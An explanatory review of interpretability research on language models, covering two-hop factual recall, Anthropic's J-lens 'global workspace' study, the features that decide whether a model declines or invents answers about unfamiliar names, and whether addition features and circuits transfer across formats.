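Models often fail on a two-hop question even though they can recall both facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) credits Press and colleagues (2023) with naming this the compositionality gap. It also notes that later layers often don't use the bridge entity even when the model has retrieved it correctly.

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a model can fail to combine two facts because it looks up the second one too late. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the paper found that the model identifies John Lennon in its early layers and only then looks up his spouse. That lookup happens in later layers, which may not contain the fact that Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono. A model that can recall this fact when the prompt names Lennon may therefore fail to recall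 it when it has to work out Lennon first.

Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching, which copies the activity from a later layer into an earlier one and lets the model continue from there. The layers that store facts about Lennon then run again, this time on the copied activity. For up to 66% of the questions a model had answered wrongly, they found a back-patch that produced the right answer.

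That figure is an upper limit on how useful the method would be, because the researchers counted a question as solved if any of the patches they tried worked. The result still supports the explanation, since the model evidently had the fact somewhere. The explanation also fits Hochman and colleagues' finding that many single facts have an alternative retrieval path that ends in later layers. If the model can also use those layers for the second hop, chaining would work for some facts but not others.

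Failures probably have causes besides timing. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou traced how support for each answer builds up across layers and positions for prompts such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is". They attribute many failures to competition between conflicting answers at the stage where the model uses the relation to extract an attribute. Here, "Mozart" and "spouse" could together support his wife, Constanze, although the right answer is his father, Leopold.

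The first hop can be weaker too. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) uses the neurons associated with a fact to score how strongly a model recalls it. The scores fell markedly when the same facts appeared in two-hop questions. Asking the model to reason step by step raised the scores, much more for the first fact than for the second.

The model may also retrieve the bridge entity in a form that the second hop can't use. For example, it may represent Texas differently as the answer to "which state contains Dallas?" than as the subject of "the capital of Texas is". *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) proposes that models connect these representations through an association between an entity and itself. It tests for this association in pretrained models with a task in which they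 repeat names.

All these explanations assume that the model takes the hops in sequence. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) points out that a model might instead encode a combined relation, such as "capital of the state containing", and apply it in one step. Texas would then not need to appear as an intermediate result.

### Concepts a model is poised to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), published by Anthropic in July 2026, presents a more general method for finding and replacing such intermediate steps. The method looks for directions in the residual stream that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later in the text. The paper mainly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5. "Global workspace" refers to a theory of human consciousness in which a small amount of information becomes available to many mental processes,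 but the findings on recall don't depend on that comparison.

Their tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures how a tiny change in the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t affects the final layer at the same position or a later one, t′. They average this effect over positions and about 1,000 prompts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying J(ℓ) by the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Averaging over many prompts favours directions that generally make the model more likely to output a word, such as "spider", over directions that raise the word's score for reasons specific to one prompt.

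At any one position, only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of all such small combinations the J-space. Activity in the J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the total variance. Its contents are interpretable from roughly a third of the way through the network until shortly before the output, so the method may miss a bridge entity that the model identifies in earlier layers.

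One test prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To replace it with "ant", the researchers measure how much of each word's direction the activity contains, exchange the two amounts, and leave everything else unchanged. If the activity contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", they subtract 4 units of "spider" and add 4 of "ant". This swap changes the model's answer from 8 to 6.

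On 50 two-hop prompts, replacing the intermediate concept with a random one of the same kind made the model's top answer match the replacement in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The method also revealed intermediate results in arithmetic.

To find out whether the J-space has a special role, they also built a vector for each intermediate concept without using the J-lens. They averaged the model's activity over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways and subtracted the average over all concepts. They then split each vector into the part inside the J-space, about 10–15% of its variance, and the remainder. The results on 90 two-hop prompts were:

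| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions themselves | 60% |
| The part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space activity held at its original value | 6% |

The small part inside the J-space therefore produces most of the effect. The last row suggests that the rest works mainly by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space.

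### One France for several questions

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether many later steps can use the same bridge entity. They replaced the direction for France with the one for China, making the same swap for different questions. The model then answered questions about France with China's capital, language and continent. Like the California swap, this suggests that the model can use a new entity in an existing step.

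The swap worked less often in a larger test, which covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each and 192 trials in total. It produced the intended answer in 76 trials (40%), and doubling its strength raised this to 101 (53%). Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, reasonably describes this as meaningful evidence of reuse but not of perfect control.

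Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space to begin with. Countries worked best and number words worst. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model either handles small whole numbers outside the J-space or represents them in directions that don't match its number tokens.

They also removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-hop prompts dropped from near-perfect to almost zero, but scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely changed. The researchers therefore conclude that one-step recall can proceed without the J-space.

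However, on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer instead of choosing it, the same treatment lowered Sonnet 4.5's performance to well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Recognising a correct answer is evidently more robust than producing one. Trivia questions often describe their subject without naming it, so some may also contain a hidden first hop. Performance on school maths problems fell much less when the model could reason in writing than when it had to answer directly.

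The France swap is compatible with the idea that one-step recall doesn't need the J-space, even though "the capital of France is" requires only one fact. Removing a direction takes away one source of evidence, and the model can still use what it has about France elsewhere in its activity. Swapping in China adds evidence for a wrong answer, so it can change an answer that the model could have found without the J-space.

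### Is it France or Frenchness?

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses to the study from outside researchers invited by Anthropic. One commentator, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, finds the main claims convincing but raises an alternative explanation for two-hop recall. Given "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model might connect champagne with a general quality of Frenchness and, in parallel, work out that the answer should be a capital. Adding the two would give Paris without the model first identifying France and then looking up its capital.

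Gurnee and colleagues found that in Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer. This is some evidence against the explanation that the direction for the intermediate concept works only because it already contains part of the answer. If that were so, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Nanda accepts this result as a reason to think that explanation unlikely.

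His own replication, with two junior researchers, applied the J-lens to the open model Qwen 3.6 27B and got less favourable results. Swapping the intermediate concept changed answers to two-hop questions, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. He suspects the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included too many pairs like France and Paris, whose vectors may differ by little more than a direction for "capital city".

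The same alternative could also explain the Dallas experiments. Features for a general Texan quality, combined with "say a capital", would also produce Austin, and replacing them with Californian ones would produce Sacramento. The spider prompt is a better test because 8 isn't related to spiders the way Paris is related to France. In Gemma 3 4B, Hugging Face found "spiders" at the top of the J-lens list in layers 22 to 24, before "legs" appeared in layer 25, but didn't try replacing the spider with an ant.

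## How does a model decide whether it knows the answer?

A model's weights connect Michael Jordan with basketball but don't connect the invented name Michael Batkin with any sport. The model must still predict a next word when given the prompt "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", and Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Pickleball" and a short description of the game. Lindsey and colleagues consider this reasonable because, in ordinary text, some sport is likely to follow those words. Researchers call such invented answers hallucinations.

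In a conversation, Haiku avoids such guesses because Anthropic trained it to do so as an assistant. It apologises and declines to answer when a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, but answers "Basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan.

### Declining by default

Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace how the model produces the first word of the apology. Features for sport push the model towards naming a sport, as they do for Jordan. "Can't answer" features, which are also active when an assistant questions a user's premise or admits to lacking information, push it towards an apology. For Batkin, the "can't answer" features outweigh the sport features.

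The "can't answer" features get much of their input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and an assistant, so Haiku leans towards declining by default. Features for unfamiliar names add to this tendency. They receive input from the separate tokens of "Michael Batkin" and from a general feature for first names, so they also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

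When a name is familiar, such as Michael Jordan, its features activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features. The model then doesn't apologize for being unable to answer, and the features that favor "basketball" determine its answer.

To test this account, the researchers raised the "known" features on the Batkin prompt, and Haiku stopped declining and named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited the "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified", although it could have answered correctly. The chess answer shows that the "known" features allow Haiku to answer but don't provide the answer itself.

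Other results fit less well. Activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### Known and unknown entities in open models

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found similar features in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs, and asked the models for facts about each one, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They labelled a subject known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

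They then examined sparse autoencoder features at the last token of each name. For every feature and every type of subject, they calculated

separation = (share of known subjects on which it is active) − (share of unknown subjects on which it is active)

and ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types. For example, a feature that scored 0.9 on players but 0.2 on songs would rank below one that scored 0.5 on everything. They chose the top feature as the known-entity feature, and found the unknown-entity feature by reversing the subtraction. They excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random text. The best features were in the middle layers.

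In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", while the unknown-entity feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The features' correlation with the probability of the current token was below 0.07 in all three models, so they don't simply track how predictable the text is.

The researchers also tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity feature was active on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama. The known-entity feature was active on 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively. The unknown-entity feature was active more often, as expected, but in the Gemma models it was inactive on almost half of the new songs.

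The next experiment used the features to steer the chat versions of the models, although the features came from versions without chat training. On 100 questions about unknown subjects of each type, raising the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B decline to answer almost every time. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline far less often. Chat training therefore seems to reuse an existing signal of familiarity. Raising the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama.

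The steering was again strong, about twice the length of the residual stream vector, and its effect was uneven. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B said that Leo Barnhorst, a player it doesn't know, was born in Berlin. At a strength of 400, it said it couldn't find any information about him, but at 500 it called him a professional soccer player.

### Attention to the subject

Ferrando and colleagues also found that these features affect recall. In Gemma 2 2B, the attention heads that carry a subject's attributes to the last position attend more to known subjects than to unknown ones. Raising the unknown-entity feature at the end of a name reduced this attention, even for known subjects, and raising the known-entity feature increased it. The Haiku graphs could not have shown this effect because they hold attention fixed. An unfamiliar name may therefore reduce how much the model retrieves, as well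 as making an apology more likely.

The researchers compared each feature's effect on attention with the effects of ten random features. The known-entity feature raised attention significantly more than all ten in both Gemma models and more than seven in Llama. The unknown-entity feature lowered it significantly more than nine in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but more than only one in Gemma 2 9B. The second-best unknown-entity feature in the 9B model lowered attention more than nine random features did, so the effect there depends on which feature is used.

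### Newer models and a different default

A 2026 study found a much stronger effect in a newer Gemma model. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, averaged Gemma-4-12B's activity over questions about well-known Polish athletes and subtracted the average for obscure and invented ones. Adding or subtracting this direction at one layer changed how often the model declined, with 42 names in each group:

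| Athletes | No steering | Towards familiar | Towards unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Real but obscure | 81% | 0% | not reported |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | not reported |

When steered towards familiarity, the model fluently invented biographies. Random directions of the same strength ruined its text but never made it decline to answer. However, Brzezinka estimated the direction from the same athletes used in the test, and also applied it while the model wrote its answer. The experiment shows that the direction can control refusal, but not that the model's own familiarity signal normally does.

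Familiarity alone can't explain when Gemma-4-12B declines, since it declined 52–64% of the time on real people but only 3% on cities. The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models in the study (the first two are Polish) never declined in 1,600 answers each, 400 of them about invented names. Yet a probe could distinguish real names from invented ones in all of these models, so they evidently have information about familiarity but don't use it to decline. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports a similar split in a wider panel, where some models often decline on little-known names and others always produce a confident biography.

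Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, argues that Qwen3-1.7B has the opposite default and tries to answer unless something makes it decline. It declined 147 of 784 questions. All 147 were about events after its training data ended, and nearly every question about such events named a year. It declined none of the 153 questions about obscure earlier facts, although it got 102 of them wrong. A recent date in the question therefore seems more likely to make the model decline than an unfamiliar subject.

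Kazei found features that mark an upcoming refusal but none that mark an invented answer. This is weaker evidence, because the feature dictionary came from the version of the model without chat training and explained only half the variance in the activity. In a more revealing steering experiment, pushing the model towards refusal made 97% of its wrong answers open with typical refusal words, such as "As of", but only 30% became actual refusals, and the rest still gave an answer. Forcing the model to begin with those words, without changing its internal activity, produced about the same share of refusals.

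These differences make sense if the default comes from chat training. Haiku itself guesses a sport for Batkin outside the conversational format. According to Ferrando and colleagues, the developers of Gemma 2 also tried to reduce hallucinations by including training examples that encourage refusals. Haiku's circuit is therefore best understood as one way to use familiarity, and other models may use it differently.

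### When the name is familiar but the fact is missing

If a familiar name suppresses the default, a model should be prone to invent answers about people it has heard of but knows little about. Lindsey and colleagues found such a case when they asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher on their own team, Haiku declined.

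None of the "known answer" features were active for Batson. Several were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Weak activity could be enough to prevent the apology. Suppose the "can't answer" features are active only if their total input is above 0, and for Jordan they receive 3 from the conversational format and −6 from the "known answer" features. At half strength, the "known answer" features would contribute −3 for Karpathy, so the total would be 0 and the "can't answer" features would stay inactive.

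When the researchers strongly inhibited the "known" features on the Karpathy prompt, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku eventually declined to answer. Raising the "known" features on the Batson prompt made Haiku invent an answer. These interventions support the explanation for only one natural hallucination, and they don't show how many invented answers arise this way.

Broader evidence that familiarity and knowledge can come apart comes from Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, which tested four Bielik models. Probes distinguished famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly in every model, but the models' ability to answer "Who is…?" about the 42 famous athletes depended heavily on size:

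| Model size (parameters) | Probe score (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Athletes described correctly in all five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.99 | 0 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.00 | 2 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.99 | 10 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 1.00 | 19 of 42 |

The strict grading counted some truncated answers as wrong. With more lenient grading, the numbers were 6, 16, 24 and 33, still a steep rise. The smaller models often identified an athlete correctly and then added invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. These errors show that a model can register a name as familiar without having reliable facts about the person. They don't show that familiarity had suppressed a refusal, because the four models declined only 2 of 2,520 questions.

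A model can also treat a name as familiar when it shouldn't. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14–20% of invented names. This result covers only what the models wrote, so similar features may or may not be responsible.

It may also be too simple to call the fact "missing". Haiku's answer about Karpathy had some basis, since he is known for work on deep learning and the paper is a landmark in that field. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) finds that wrong answers based on a strong association with the subject involve much the same internal recall process as correct ones. On such answers, detectors that read a Llama model's internal activity scored only about 0.48 to 0.69.

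### Is there a separate check on the fact?

The known-entity and unknown-entity features respond to the subject's name. Ferrando and colleagues measured them at a point where the prompt might not yet have specified which fact to recall, so these features can't compare an answer with a stored fact. The label "known answer" for some of Haiku's features is therefore easy to misread. Several of those features were active when Haiku gave a wrong answer about Karpathy.

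Some models have internal signals that predict whether an answer will be right. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2B, an older model, that separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.73 after they excluded refusals. The feature is also active on phrases such as "remains under investigation". Kazei predicted whether Llama 3.2 3B would answer correctly about 25 percentage points more accurately from the model's internal activity than from the question's text. On the same questions, the advantage was only about 4 points for Qwen3-1.7B.

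Even these signals might partly reflect familiarity, since models tend to answer more accurately about well-known subjects. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) trains probes to predict something more specific, whether a model will recall a particular attribute of a subject. The clearest test would compare two questions about the same person, one the model can answer and one it can't, such as Karpathy's field and the title of one of his papers. The name is equally familiar in both, so if a signal differed between them, and altering it changed whether the model answered, that would be evidence that the model checks whether it knows the specific fact.

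## Do the addition features work outside the sums they were found on?

Researchers found the addition features on bare sums such as "36+59=", but models also have to add in longer calculations, word problems, tables and questions about dates. Features that worked only after "a+b=" would explain little of what a model does with numbers. Several studies have therefore tested the addition features on prompts that look less and less like a bare sum.

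Reusing a feature is different from reusing a whole circuit. A model reuses a feature if the same unit does the same job in two prompts, such as turning "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "ends in 5". To reuse the circuit, it must also bring the numbers to that feature through the same attention heads and pass the result on in the same way. In "Ann has 36 apples and buys 59 more", the numbers are in different places than in "36 + 59", and no plus sign connects them. A model might need other heads to fetch these numbers but still use the same neurons to add them.

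### A sum inside a longer calculation

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out (4+5)*3. The model answers 27 without writing the 9 first. Its addition features, which would produce the final answer if the sum were on its own, produce an intermediate result here, and the model then multiplies it by 3.

On 36+59, the features for the sum raise the score of 95. If the features for 4+5 affected the output in the same way, they would push the model towards answering 9. Other parts of the model, perhaps ones that register the brackets and the multiplication sign, must therefore influence how the model uses the sum, while the addition step itself can stay the same.

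### Word problems and Python code

A model's accuracy depends heavily on how a problem is written. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), Naganna, Sijan and Kalita found that Llama 3 8B solved 75% of 2,520 multiplication problems written in symbols, 97% in Python code and 65% in words. The model might use separate neurons for each format, or the same neurons with better or worse input.

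The researchers studied Llama models with 8, 3 and 1 billion parameters. For each format and operation, they collected up to 200 prompts that the model answered correctly, using half to find the important neurons and half to test them. In the largest model, layer 19 was the first where a probe could read the answer with more than 50% accuracy, whatever the format. They therefore looked only at neurons from layer 16 onwards, at the last token of the prompt.

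They scored each neuron by replacing its activity with its activity on a different problem and calculating

effect = ½ × [(P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r)]

Here r is the right answer, r′ is the answer to the other problem, and P and P\* are the probabilities before and after the replacement. If the probability of r′ rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and the probability of r falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the effect is (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.8. The researchers used attribution patching to pick 2,000 candidates in each layer, then measured their effects with activation patching and kept the top 200.

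The overlap between the formats is the number of neurons on all three lists divided by the number on at least one list. If each list has 100 neurons, of which 50 are on every list and the other 50 are on that list only, the overlap is 50/200, or 0.25. As the lists grew longer, the overlap peaked at about 50–100 neurons per layer and then fell, so the formats share their most important neurons more than their less important ones. If the formats drew on a large pool of general-purpose neurons, the overlap should have risen steadily.

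Naganna and colleagues then tested whether the shared neurons carry out the arithmetic by replacing the activity of all other late neurons with its average. On addition and subtraction, faithfulness came close to that of the full model when they took the shared neurons from lists of about 100–500 per layer. This score is somewhat generous because zero means a model with no working attention heads or MLP neurons, whereas the test left attention and the first 16 layers intact. Even an empty set of neurons would probably score above zero. The comparison with random sets of the same size is more informative. Those sets preserved less of the performance, and removing them did little harm, while removing the shared neurons quickly reduced faithfulness.

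In one experiment, the researchers repaired wrong answers. For example, if a model solved a word problem about 226 and 68 but got "226+68=" wrong, they copied the activity of the shared neurons from the word problem into the bare sum and left everything else unchanged. Copying the activity of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of failed multiplications. For division, it corrected about 90% when the activity came from word problems, but the results were less consistent when it came from code. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost nothing.

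Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share a circuit, and that a model fails in one format because the circuit is in the wrong state. The repairs support the first claim better than the second. Late neurons may already carry much of the finished answer, so copying their activations from a successful run can copy the answer too. The repairs show that the later layers can use these neurons' output in either format, but they don't show what went wrong in the bare sum, where an earlier component may have supplied the wrong information.

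The paper describes a control in which the copied activity comes from a problem with different numbers, but it reports results only for matching numbers and random neurons. If the model gave the other problem's answer in that control, it would show that the neurons carry the answer itself. The main repair results cover only failures on bare sums, using activity copied from code or word problems, so they don't show whether activity from a bare sum can repair a failure on a word problem.

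A shared neuron might play a different role in each format, so the researchers classified the neurons separately for each one, using Nikankin and colleagues' rules. A neuron can follow several types of rule. On addition, 54% of the shared neurons had exactly the same types in all three formats, and the average overlap between two formats was 0.83. For the other operations, only 20–25% matched exactly, though the average overlap was between 0.67 and 0.76. Some labels may change only because a neuron is near the 60% threshold for a rule. Most neurons seem to keep most of their roles, but this preprint's claim that they implement the same heuristics is too strong.

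### Fetching the numbers

Attention has to bring the numbers to these neurons, and this step seems less general. According to Naganna and colleagues, *All for One* (Mamidanna and colleagues, 2025) identified a small set of attention connections that carry the two numbers to the last token. These connections were not enough for word problems or code.

The two findings are compatible, because the tests on shared neurons left attention intact. In a word problem, the model must also identify the relevant numbers and the operation. Once that information reaches the last token, the same neurons can use it.

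Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a model small enough to show this arrangement in full. It has two layers with one attention head each, and an MLP only in the second. The prompts assign numbers to letters and then ask for a sum, such as "c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19", where the answer is 36. Sums wrap round to 0 at 59.

At the position of 17, the first attention layer records that this number belongs to b. At the final "=", it records that the sum involves b and 19. The second attention layer then matches the two records of b to fetch 17, much as an induction head finds the name after "Aunt". The MLP adds 17 and 19. If the prompt contains "17+19" instead, attention fetches both numbers directly, and the MLP adds them in the same way.

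Exoo and colleagues found that the vectors reaching the MLP were almost identical for the two kinds of prompt when the numbers were the same. When they isolated the final steps and supplied pairs of numbers directly, this part of the model got 99.94% of the sums right. The full model also handled combinations missing from its training data. For example, if training never required 1+3 in any form, the model could still add 3 to a letter that stood for 1, and it got 99.4% of such cases right.

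The model has only one MLP, so it had to learn addition there. It could still have used different neurons for letters and numbers, but the near-identical inputs suggest that it didn't. A large language model has many more places to keep a separate method for each format, so the overlap in the Llama models is more surprising than the overlap here.

### Sums in pictures

In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 4 12B additions and subtractions both as text and as images, such as 17+35 and 91−39, which both equal 52. All the answers were below 100, and the researchers used only problems that the model solved in both forms.

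Researchers looked in the residual stream at layer 43 of 48, just before the model began its answer, for 22 directions that control the result. Copying the activity along these directions from another prompt should make the model give that prompt's answer. The researchers found a separate set of directions for each combination of form and operation, and the copying worked in 69–86% of cases.

They then tried using one condition's directions in another and calculated

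recovery = (borrowed − random) / (own − random)

where each term is the success rate with that set of directions. If a condition's own directions change 80% of answers, random ones change none and borrowed ones change 40%, recovery is 50%. The average results were:

| Directions borrowed from | Recovery |
|---|---|
| The other operation, same form | 77.3% |
| The other form, same operation | 53.2% |
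| The other form, after a rotation | 71.8% |
| The other form, after a rotation and rescaling | 91.4% |

Changing the answer from 52 to 71 shifts the model's activity. In images, the shift points in a different direction and is only about 0.65 times as long as in text. However, a single rotation and rescaling, fitted on some problems, also converts the shifts between text and images for other problems. Rescaling alone recovered less than 1%, and a random rotation also failed.

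This is only partial reuse by the definition used for features. A feature writes along one fixed direction, so a feature for 52 in text would not have its full effect in an image. Text and images share more completely the arrangement of numbers relative to one another. The evidence also concerns the result more than the addition, because Juan and colleagues found the same arrangement when the model only had to repeat a number. The model may still use the same addition neurons for text and images in earlier layers.

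Gemma 4 writes its answers one digit at a time, so the study could also test whether the model has the whole answer before it starts writing. The researchers split the 22 directions into nine that strongly affect the next digit and 13 that barely affect it. They set the nine for an answer of 52 and the 13 for 57. The model still wrote 5 first, but then favoured 7 as the next digit in 77.6% of cases, which suggests it had prepared the second digit before writing the first.

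One result suggests that the circles found in Llama may not carry over to Gemma 4. The 11 directions most closely aligned with waves recovered 84% of the effect in Llama 3.1 8B but only 23% in Gemma. However, the researchers measured this near the end of Gemma's network, so the result can't rule out circles in the middle layers. Wen and colleagues' test of the final layer in Qwen3-4B has the same limitation. Juan and colleagues also tested Ministral 3 14B and reproduced their main findings about shared number representations, so those findings are not specific to Gemma.

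### Sums that the text never states

Lindsey and colleagues found Haiku's "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature active in a table of astronomical measurements, a column of costs and a citation from the journal *Polymer*. These passages contain no explicit addition problem, but the model can work out the next number in each by adding.

The citation gives the volume number, 36, and the model has to predict the year of publication. *Polymer* was founded in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, or 1995 for volume 36. The last two digits come from 36+59, the same sum as in the original prompt, but the citation contains neither 59 nor a plus sign. The model has to supply the starting year from what it learned about the journal in training.

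The model might have memorised that volume 36 appeared in 1995, in which case the addition feature could be active without contributing to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by replacing the feature with the corresponding one for two numbers ending in 9. The prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit, since 9+9 ends in 8. The correct year for volume 39 is also 1998.

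This is strong evidence that the feature does the same job in a very different text. But the search started from passages where the feature was active, so it can't show how often the model uses the feature when a text requires such a sum. For many journals, Haiku may have memorised the years or may not have learned when the first volume appeared. One could test this by checking how often the feature is active in citations from many journals and volumes where the relevant digits are 6 and 9.

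### Six months after August

Questions about months are even less like a bare sum because neither the starting point nor the answer is a number. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 into February. The model represents months on a circle at the token for the month, but they found that it doesn't get the answer by moving around that circle.

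Two experiments support this account. In the first, the researchers took the model's representation of the sum from "6+8=" at layer 18 and inserted it into a question about months. The model then tended to answer "February", whatever the original question. They did the same with weekdays and hours. In all three tasks, the model gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. For months, it did so about as often as it answers such questions correctly without intervention.

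In the second experiment, the researchers inserted the representation from the August question into an ordinary sum. The model tended to answer 14, rather than the "February" or 2 it might have given if it had already worked out the month. Across the month questions, it never named a month, and it gave the expected sum in more than 60% of cases, including answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds digit in these questions because the sums are always small.

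The model also distinguished sums that lead to the same month. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but the inserted activity made the model answer 3 or 15 as appropriate. A method based on a 12-position circle would lose this difference. The circular pattern for the answer also became reliably detectable at the last token only in layers 22–25, well after the model had combined the two numbers.

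This two-step method helps to explain some of the model's mistakes. If the question is which month comes 20 months after October, the sum is 10 + 20 = 30 and the answer is June. When the model got such questions wrong, inserting its activity into a sum still revealed the right total in 63% of cases, so it had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month. Even for offsets of up to 12 months, where it answered 82% of questions correctly, most errors occurred when the answer fell in the next year.

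Feucht and colleagues also used the probes trained on sums to steer the model's answers to the month questions, again with greatly enlarged circles. Four months after March is July, which corresponds to a sum of 7. When they changed the activity to represent 6, the model's predictions shifted towards June. Together with the 28 neurons the model uses for both tasks, these results make months the best-supported case of reuse in a different task. They also show that a model can reuse a method that doesn't suit the new task especially well. Ye and colleagues' "+1" heads are also used in cipher tasks, but they supply only the shift.

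### Does the whole circuit carry over?

The results so far mostly concern neurons, features and directions, but other studies compare whole circuits. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) found circuits for ten tasks in five Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. For each task, they kept the 2.5% of connections with the highest attribution scores, then measured the circuit's faithfulness on every other task.

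The table shows some of the results for Qwen3-8B. The columns are the tasks on which the researchers tested each circuit.

| Circuit found on | "2\*1+3" | "two times one plus three" | "The keys on the cabinet are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating with numerals | 0.60 | 0.53 | −0.01 |
| Calculating with number words | 0.61 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Writing an expression in words, without calculating | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
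| Choosing "is" or "are" | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.13 |

The circuits for numerals and number words are almost interchangeable, which suggests that the two formats share more than the addition neurons. However, neither circuit fully accounts for its own task. Across the five models, the numeral circuit scored only 0.41–0.61 on the sums it came from.

Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and language use largely separate circuits. The table supports this in one direction. The calculation circuits are useless for choosing "is" or "are", but the grammar circuit recovers 0.24 on calculation, which is 40% of the calculation circuit's own score. Language circuits may include general-purpose connections that arithmetic also needs. In Gemma 2 2B, the grammar circuit recovers only 0.02 on calculation, so the overlap varies between models.

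The circuit for writing an expression in words did even better on calculation, although writing out an expression requires no arithmetic. This may be partly because keeping a fixed 2.5% of connections includes some that the writing task doesn't need. When the researchers instead used the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.85 on its own task, the circuits for writing expressions transferred less well.

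They also asked models which part of an expression such as 6+2\*5 comes first. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for this task recovered only 0.24 on calculation. They suspect that models don't work out the order as a separate step before calculating. It remains unclear how Haiku determines what to do with 9, the sum of 4 and 5, in (4+5)\*3.

The main evidence against general circuits comes from small changes in a prompt. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made variants of four tasks and found a separate circuit for each variant. They then tested whether each circuit worked on other variants of the same task. Over three models and 136 pairs of variants, they found:

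| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Naming the person who receives something | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Naming the object in a given box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

On the box task, a circuit for one item in the list can fail badly on questions about another. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the first of eight items scored 0.93 on questions about that item but only 0.27 on questions about the last. A researcher who tested only the first position could easily have concluded that the circuit worked for every position.

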